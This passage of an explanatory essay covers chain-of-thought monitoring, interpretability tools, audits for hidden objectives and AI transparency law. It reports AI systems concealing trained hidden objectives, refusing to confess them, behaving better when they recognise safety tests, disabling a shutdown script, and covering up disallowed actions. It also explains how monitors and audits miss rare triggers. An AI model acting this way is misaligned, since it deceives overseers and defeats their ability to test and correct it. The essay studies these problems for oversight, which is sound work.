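*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the real reasoning happens in the activations. The written reasoning still has value as evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors that read it did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was more informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend reading the written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that the opportunity to do so may not last.

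The invented numbers from the cue test show how text that omits the cause three times out of four can still be useful. Suppose that the cue really did change all 80 answers, and that the reasoning wrongly blames it for 10 of the other 920:

| | Reasoning names the cue | Reasoning doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Cue made no difference | 10 | 910 | 920 |
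| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Before reading anything, an auditor would put the chance that the cue changed a given answer at 8 per cent. If the reasoning names the cue, the chance rises to 67 per cent (20 out of 30). If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent (60 out of 970). Reading the reasoning can therefore help an auditor find problems across thousands of files, but the auditor can't rely on it to certify that a file is free of them.

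Written reasoning is also more complete for some tasks than for others. In 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed Chen and colleagues' test by hiding the answer behind a puzzle that the model could solve only by writing out the steps. The reasoning then almost always showed the model using the cue. Readers can therefore expect to learn most from the reasoning when a task is too long for a model to complete without writing, such as planning a complex series of actions on a computer. As models improve, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

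A model can reject a job applicant without writing out any reasoning, so any reasoning it does write is optional. The employer can still test a stated reason by changing the application form. If the employer plans to tell the applicant that she was rejected for lacking a forklift licence, it can run the model twenty times on her form as submitted and twenty times with a licence added, then compare the results. If the model rejects her just as often either way, the explanation is false. If adding the licence gets her accepted, the employer has a true reason that she can act on, although there may be others that nobody thought to test.

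## What inspecting a model's internals can establish

An employer can test the stated reason for one rejection by changing the form and running the model again. An overseer who has to judge the whole model can't do that for every form people might submit. Looking inside the model might help, but how much depends on what the overseer wants to claim. Suppose a developer suspects that its model recognises safety tests and behaves better during them. Someone might then make any of these claims:

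- Representation: the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use.
- Causation: that difference changes what the model does.
- Absence: nothing in the model would make it behave dangerously in ordinary use.

Researchers can often support a claim that a large language model represents something, and sometimes a claim that the representation causes a behavior. But they have no reliable way to establish that something is absent from the model, which is what an overseer deciding about a release cares about most.

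### Four tools for looking inside

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from examples that people have labelled | A score for one concept, chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | A huge number of unlabelled activations | A dictionary of directions, and the few that are active in a given text |
| Circuit tracing | A prompt, and a stand-in network that imitates the model | A diagram of which parts affected which others |
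| Steering | A prompt, and a direction to add or subtract | The model's output with that change |

A probe is the simplest of these. To build one for test recognition, researchers might run the model on a thousand safety tests and a thousand ordinary requests and record the activation vector h each time. They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

score = w·h + b

tends to be positive for tests and negative for ordinary requests. Suppose activations have two dimensions, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. An activation vector of (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and one of (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts these scores into probabilities of 88 and 27 per cent that the model is reading a test.

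A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, which turned up the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o, needs no labels. If it rebuilds a vector h from directions d₁, d₂, … with strengths f₁, f₂, …, its training reduces

‖ h − Σ fᵢdᵢ ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another language model then read the passages in which a direction is most active and name the direction. The name is a guess about what those passages have in common, and the formula includes no test of whether the guess is right.

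Circuit tracing produced the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59. Steering changes the computation while the model is running, as in the experiments on dialect and on misbehaviour after fine-tuning. The other tools only describe the computation, so researchers usually follow them with steering or a similar intervention before claiming to have found a cause.

### Information that a model may not use

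If a probe can distinguish tests from ordinary requests, the model's activations contain information that differs between them. The model may not use that information, just as a loan officer may have an applicant's postcode on file and never look at it. Researchers built probes for many grammatical and other properties between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues caution that one still has to consider what conclusions the presence of information justifies.

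Probes can also detect the wrong property. If the thousand tests mention invented companies more often than the ordinary requests do, a probe may detect invented companies instead of tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) collects checks against this kind of error. One is to repeat the procedure with scrambled labels or on a network with random weights, where there should be nothing to find. Another is to try the finished probe on different kinds of text, such as real requests that mention invented companies.

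Finding a representation inside a model does not establish that it affects the model's behaviour, which needs separate evidence. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. An overseer who knew only that a probe could detect the awareness might reasonably, but wrongly, have discarded all the model's test results.

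### Changing the internals to find causes

A small experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides most of the evidence one would want for a causal claim. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the drop to a direction associated with refusal, which interacted with directions that detect harm to keep the model from attending to the correct option. Subtracting the refusal direction alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent, recovering about 45 of the 52 lost points.

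The researchers ask readers to treat this as they would preliminary results at a lab meeting, but it is still good evidence that the direction causes most of the wrong answers. It doesn't establish whether the model was deceiving the user. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the fall to 48.1 per cent may mean that the model could no longer identify the right answer, or that it could but deliberately gave the wrong one about half the time. The attention-based explanation seems to fit the first possibility better, though it doesn't rule out the second.

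Any large enough disturbance will change a model's behaviour, so an intervention also has to be specific. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to show that intervening on a component changes the target behaviour as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effects of general damage to the model for evidence of what the component does. An intervention that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mentions "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. A component that matters a great deal in normal operation can therefore appear unimportant in the experiment.

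The choice of measure can also decide which component looks important. Suppose restoring component A raises the log-odds of the right answer by 3 on a prompt where the model already gave it a probability of 95 per cent. Restoring component B raises the log-odds by 2 on a prompt where the probability was 27 per cent. A has the larger effect in log-odds, but B has a far larger effect in probability, because it raises the probability from 27 to 73 per cent while A raises it from 95 to just under 100. Lan and colleagues warn that such choices can reverse a ranking, and a reader could not tell from the headline result that this had happened.

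They also describe a disagreement that peer review failed to settle. Two teams published contradictory explanations of how the same small networks had learned a mathematical operation, and both papers passed review. A later paper found that each was partly right and that the teams' methods had made their results incomparable. These networks were tiny enough for researchers to study completely. An overseer reading a single team's account of a commercial model that nobody else can examine has much less protection against error.

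### A perfect score that depended on the test

The best-known use of steering in a safety decision was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had also become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and its outputs sometimes mentioned this.

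Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments in which researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training and became active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. This supports the claim that the model represents these concepts internally. The researchers then tried to weaken the representations to see what the model did.

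According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers got some of their directions from a sparse autoencoder and others from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether they introduced a scenario as fiction or as real. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the resulting rate of misalignment at roughly 8 per cent.

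The 8 per cent figure was measured while directions were being subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, and this steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Customers use the model without steering, so the figure should not be read as the rate at which it misbehaves with them. The steering may also have disturbed other things, such as the model's grasp of the situation or its attention to ethical considerations. One control is to subtract random directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model's awareness of a test and not from side effects.

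The experiment does support the conclusion that the 0 per cent depended partly on the model recognising the tests. Without it, outsiders could only suspect this. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, had found low rates of deception but, as Fortune (2025) reported, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being evaluated was partly responsible. An overseer can't do much with that uncertainty, but can reasonably ask for new tests once an experiment has shown that a score changes when the model is less aware of being tested.

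Evidence from internals was useful here because it undermined a claim of safety. Supporting such a claim would have been harder, because if the steered model had still behaved perfectly, it might have been safe, or it might have recognised the tests in a way the chosen directions didn't capture.

### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder task in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how reward models score answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. One flaw, which they invented, was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had instilled it.

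Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training text. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed. This result is encouraging for audits, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search training documents that described the flaws. The sample was also very small, with four teams and one model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can try their own auditing methods on it.

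A larger experiment found weaker results for the tools that need access to a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, into an open Llama model in four different ways. They also trained all 56 models not to confess. The models that had learned their behaviour from written documents admitted it in response to about 51 per cent of direct questions before that training, and about 2 per cent after the more effective version of it. Asking a model about its own objectives is therefore a poor test if any of its training discouraged honest answers.

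An AI agent then investigated each model, choosing what to say to it and keeping a log of suspicions. The researchers tested the agent with 13 different sets of tools, running it 16 times per model with each set. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the hidden behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. The most successful tools raised its success rate above 50 per cent and needed only black-box access. These tools used another language model to write varied prompts, sent them all to the target model, and returned the results.

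Tools for inspecting internals helped mainly on the easier models, though the gains there were sometimes large. For one group of models, activation oracles raised the success rate for identifying opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. Sparse autoencoders also occasionally gave a direct clue to a behaviour. When the researchers gave 50 bland prompts to one of the models that opposed AI regulation, its most active directions included a cluster about AI governance and oversight, which gave the agent a topic to ask about.

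Some tools did well when the researchers judged their output directly but added little to the agent's success. The agent often used a good tool only five or ten times and then went back to conversation. It followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and mistook it for an ordinary quirk. Human auditors may do better, but a regulator with a small staff would also have to get from a long list of active directions to a correct hypothesis about the model's hidden behaviour.

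The gap between black-box and white-box tools may narrow. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave auditing agents their method for translating activations into text. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, these agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Such access was one of the confounding factors in the 2025 game, and this result removes it, at least for this method.

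Success rates of this kind make audits look more reliable than they are. In *AuditBench*, the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so an audit could count as successful with nine wrong guesses. All 56 models also had something to find, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that had none.

### Why absence is hardest to establish

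Inspectors can show that a model contains a hidden objective by finding it once, but they can't conclude from an unsuccessful search that there is none unless they know the search would have found any that existed.

Behavioural testing has this problem too, and its size can be calculated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that it behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen tests is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 per cent. Passing all 10,000 tests therefore doesn't comfortably rule out such a model, which would misbehave about 3,000 times in ten million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. One of the *AuditBench* models gives gushing feedback only to people who seem to work at Anthropic, so tests that never mention the company would miss this behaviour, however many were run.

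Inspection can also miss a mechanism that responds only to a rare cue. The weights are all there whatever the prompt, but the tools mostly examine activations, which depend on the prompt, so the mechanism can stay inactive throughout the inspection. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder is incomplete too. Google DeepMind reports a significant reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away", and nobody knows whether the missing part is noise or something important.

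Even when the dictionary includes a direction for a general concept, that direction may not respond to some examples because a more specific direction responds to them instead. Researchers call this absorption. A direction for "words that begin with S" might be active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own direction. An auditor who looked for deception using the general direction could miss a kind of deception that has its own direction.

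A model can also misbehave without a part dedicated to misbehaviour, by using representations it needs for harmless tasks. It needs a representation of lying to write a detective story, and information about poisonous chemicals to warn people about them. Finding these representations doesn't show that anything is wrong, and the danger may come from a combination of them that nobody has seen in use.

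A monitor that checks live conversations avoids part of the difficulty, because it doesn't have to predict which prompts people will write. It has a different problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad. In a million conversations:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 99 of them.
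- 999,900 are good, and it flags 9,999 of them.
- The chance that a flagged conversation is bad is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1 per cent.

About 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector could fairly be advertised as 99 per cent accurate. A developer that shut down accounts because of an alarm alone would mostly punish innocent users.

The detector is still useful for deciding where to look. At five minutes per conversation, staff would need about 840 hours to read the flagged ones and about 83,000 to read them all. A second check also helps a lot if its errors are independent of the detector's. With the same error rates, it would flag 98 of the 99 bad conversations and only about 100 of the 9,999 good ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two probes trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do,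 the second adds little.

These figures hold only if the detector catches 99 per cent of bad cases. Researchers usually estimate that rate from cases they have planted, because they have too few natural ones. If real misbehaviour looks different inside the model and the detector catches only half of it, 50 bad conversations in a million would go undetected instead of 1, and no one could tell from the alarms.

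### Should researchers still aim for complete understanding?

If researchers could explain every part of a model, an overseer could in principle check that it contained nothing dangerous. This was a long-standing hope in the field. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Several of the largest groups have since moved away from that aim.

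Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders in the hope of getting a readable version of any activation. It expected detectors built from a few readable directions to hold up better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, but reported in 2025 that they generally didn't. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team had been lowering the reconstruction error without knowing what a given error meant in practice. After these disappointing results, it stopped prioritizing the method, though it still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

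In December 2025, team lead Neel Nanda and his colleagues set out what they call a pragmatic approach, in which researchers pick a concrete safety-related task, try the simplest methods first, and judge progress by whether the task gets done. Their main example is the Sonnet 4.5 study. They report that its best method used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them.

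Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and test a change to the prompt, without inspecting its internals. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers found confusion in the model's written reasoning about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. Relying on an inspection of the weights would have taken much longer and given a worse explanation.

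Anthropic has made a similar shift. Lindsey says the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate incidents, including attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation led to its decision. Explaining a known event in this way doesn't require an inventory of everything in the model.

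Supporters of the pragmatic turn acknowledge that it has a drawback for oversight. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". Nanda helped found the field, so a regulator who was counting on interpretability to certify the absence of dangerous mechanisms should take his view seriously.

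Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a system as complex as a language model may not have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they point to several methods that raised great excitement and then disappointed. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's representations than reconstruct its mechanisms from the smallest parts. This is a strong argument against relying on complete reverse-engineering. It applies less to the work on Sonnet 4.5, which also starts from a large-scale pattern and does not try to explain every part. In practice, the sceptics and the pragmatists now recommend rather similar experiments.

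Others think the field is giving up too early. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict the practical benefits of their work. Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious research might succeed with more time and doesn't want it to stop, but argues that the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good elsewhere.

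*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most optimistic recent case for complete understanding. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can mostly study neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) had one main function. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet explained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

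If that holds up, models are considerably less opaque than most of the field believes. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how much weight one gives to weak activity. A list of jobs also doesn't yet explain how the neurons work together. And in a model with a million neurons, 2 per cent would be 20,000 that nobody understands, and these could easily include something an overseer would want to know about.

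### Standards for evidence, and who can check it

A partly correct explanation of a model can be more dangerous than none if people stop testing because of it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying model internals, and warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". They treat this work as one method among many, to be used alongside behavioural tests, and propose a common framework for evaluating claims based on it.

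Simple comparisons would prevent some of this overconfidence. Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which often controlled outputs better than interpretability methods in the AxBench benchmark. They also ask whether a finding applies to other models and settings without anyone having to rediscover it, and whether the explanation helps its intended users.

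Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers can add failed replications, criticisms and partial results to a paper at any time, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The community would gradually turn the practices that work into guidelines, as biologists did with reporting rules for experiments on gene activity. Lan and colleagues don't want anyone to rely on the guidelines before researchers have tried them, and warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

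Their caution is sensible, because the methods change quickly. The Jacobian lens, a recent tool for reading out which concepts a model represents at its middle layers, averages measurements from many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average, and built a version that mostly discards them. A regulation that had named the original tool would have required developers to use the worse one. It would be better for a rule to specify what evidence a claim needs:

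| Claim | Evidence an overseer could ask for |
|---|---|
| The model represents something | Success on new kinds of text, and failure on scrambled labels |
| The representation drives behaviour | An effect predicted in advance, a comparison with random directions, and little change in unrelated behaviour |
| No dangerous mechanism is present | How often the same audit finds faults that someone has planted, how often it accuses clean models, and what it did not examine |

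The evidence in the last row shows an overseer only how hard the developer looked and how good the search was. It doesn't establish that what the developer looked for is absent. But a developer can produce this evidence now.

Such evidence is hard for outsiders to check because most of these methods require white-box access, which outsiders rarely have to the most capable models. Access to the weights would let an outsider repeat an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 with different directions or scenarios, but it would not be enough to show that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues describe credible verification of such an absence as "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". Without access, an overseer could choose experiments for the developer to run, but would have to trust that the developer ran them on the model it sells and reported the ones that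 failed.

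## What transparency rules make developers disclose

Outsiders who can't examine a model have to rely on what its developer and deployer tell them. Much of this disclosure is still voluntary, but laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea now require some of it. Whether a rule helps depends on what developers and deployers must disclose and to whom.

### Who could learn what

A company can disclose how it operates, what data it trained a model on, how the model performed in tests, why the model reached a particular decision, or what the model's internals look like. It can disclose this to the public, a deployer, an affected person or a regulator. The table gives an example for each combination of information and audience.

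| | Public | Deployer | Affected person | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Safety policy | Notice of updates to the model | Where to complain | Reports of serious incidents |
| Training data | Summary of the main sources | Languages covered | Whether it includes her own posts | Full list of sources |
| Test results | Headline scores | Error rates for each task | Error rate for people like her | All results, including failures |
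| A single decision | Usually nothing, for privacy | Log of the input and output | Reasons for a refusal | The log, and repeat runs |
| Internals | Published research or weights | Usually nothing | Nothing she could use | White-box access |

The information in the first three rows usually exists, so a legislature can order a company to disclose it. For the last two, a company can hand over a log or a set of weights if ordered to, but it can't disclose reasons that nobody knows.

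### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what companies disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, a category that includes language models and image generators, on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. For example, one indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed data, and another covers the amount of water used in the final training run.

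The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Developers that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open in other ways. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

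The average scores for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 37, 58 and 41, but part of the variation comes from changes in method. In 2023, the researchers collected what ten companies had already made public. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Companies could earn points by publishing new information in these reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, so most of the rise from 2023 to 2024 came from asking companies to report.

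Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote its indicators and reports making several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and its researchers collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't compare like with like. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while Amazon's fell by only 2. The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest.

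Hardly any of the 100 indicators concern a model's internals. The closest ones cover whether the developer describes the architecture in detail, whether it releases the weights, and whether users can see the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. None covers what the developer has learned about why its model behaves as it does, so a company could score 100 without being able to explain any of its model's outputs.

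The Index also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A rule could require this disclosure without any progress in interpretability. A regulator needs the information to judge whether a good score will carry over to new situations, as the experiments with blackmail scenarios showed. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is worst.

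### Documents that the law requires

This is how the main rules stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who must inform whom | About what | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever makes an automated decision → affected person | How it used her data to reach the result | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Maker of a high-risk system → deployer | Purpose, accuracy and limits | From December 2027 for lending |
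| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer → companies building on the model, the regulator and the public | Technical documents, summary of training data | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk → regulator | Serious incidents | Yes, with the same delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer → affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
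| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Model developer → European Commission | Access to the model, on demand | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers → public and state | Safety policy, risk assessments, incidents | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers → public and state | Much the same | From 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses → users and affected people | Use of AI, main criteria behind a result | Yes |
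| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender → refused applicant | Main reasons for refusal | Yes |

Most of these rules require developers to produce documents. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documents covering what the model can do and how to integrate it. The developer must also prepare a fuller set, available to the regulator on request, that adds the training method, the origin of the data and the energy used, and must publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models that may pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents.

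The required documentation includes the model's architecture, the number of its weights and, where applicable, the relevance of its different parameters. The lender with the secret scorecard could explain its parameters in five lines, but nobody could do this for a hundred billion weights. The words "where applicable" presumably exempt developers of such models from this item.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard form for these documents and also has chapters on copyright and safety. The safety chapter mentions making a model's written reasoning more transparent, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard. Signing the code does not prove compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a developer has met its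 duties. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Lawmakers delayed the part of the Act closest to ordinary life. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, performance for particular groups where relevant, and any features the system has that help explain its output. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses. The list includes assessing creditworthiness, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines.

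The Omnibus also exempts existing systems. If a private bank puts a lending system into service before the new date, the high-risk rules will apply to its operators only if they later change its design significantly. A bank that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to launch early and leave the design unchanged.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk of catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish their policy for managing such risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report incidents.

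California's law counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Evidence from inside the model might help the developer tell whether an odd event was deception or a mistake. But the law doesn't require developers to collect such evidence, and a developer that never looks inside its model may have fewer incidents to report.

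### A regulator with access to the weights

In one place, European law requires more than documents. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since the summer, specifies the access it can demand. This may include the weights, the source code, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and may extend to every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

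With that access, the Commission or its appointed experts could themselves repeat an experiment like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they would face the same difficulties as the developer's researchers, probably with less time and less experience with the model.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, evaluations are meant to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. A person with a complaint about one decision can't use Article 92 to have the model examined.

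### Reasons for a single decision

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives her a different route. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the processing necessary, but even then she can usually give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

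In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice decided that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

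A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, the intervals within which different data got the same value, and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the calculation. This is nearly everything one could publish about a scoring system.

The Court of Justice required an explanation that is simpler to read but harder to provide for a language model. It ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, and the complexity of the operations doesn't excuse the company from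 explaining them.

The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the profile that led to the refusal, including why that profile differed from the result the company had shown CK.

The Court also said that it could be enough for a company to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the system again, without looking inside it. If national courts accept such statements for language models, the strongest right to an explanation now in force will often require no interpretability research.

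The right covers only solely automated decisions, but an earlier ruling, in 2023, made it harder for companies to avoid. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover cases where a person does weigh the model's output against other factors. Its text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

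Whether Article 86 already helps a loan applicant is unclear. The Omnibus left the Act's general starting date of August 2026 unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, and Article 86 is not among the provisions it postponed. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a lending system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The required content of the explanation is also uncertain enough that Austria's Sozialministerium (social ministry) published a 60-page legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should let people recognise a violation of their rights, and so should include the system's purpose and the specific data it used.

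Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's qualifying score is not enough, and the reasons must be ones the lender actually considered. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders not to use algorithms whose complexity kept them from giving accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the law itself.

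South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is softer. It counts loan screening as a high-impact use of AI. Businesses must tell users in advance that they use high-impact AI, and must plan how to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. They have to explain these only as far as is technically feasible. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

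These laws differ on whether a company can defend itself by saying it doesn't know why its model did something. In Europe and the United States it can't, so a lender that can't find the true reasons for a model's decisions shouldn't let the model decide. South Korea may allow this defence, which means that the less anyone understands a model, the less the company using it has to explain. The Korean rule reflects the state of the research more accurately, but it gives businesses little incentive to improve that research or to choose a model they can explain.

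### A loan application in Vienna

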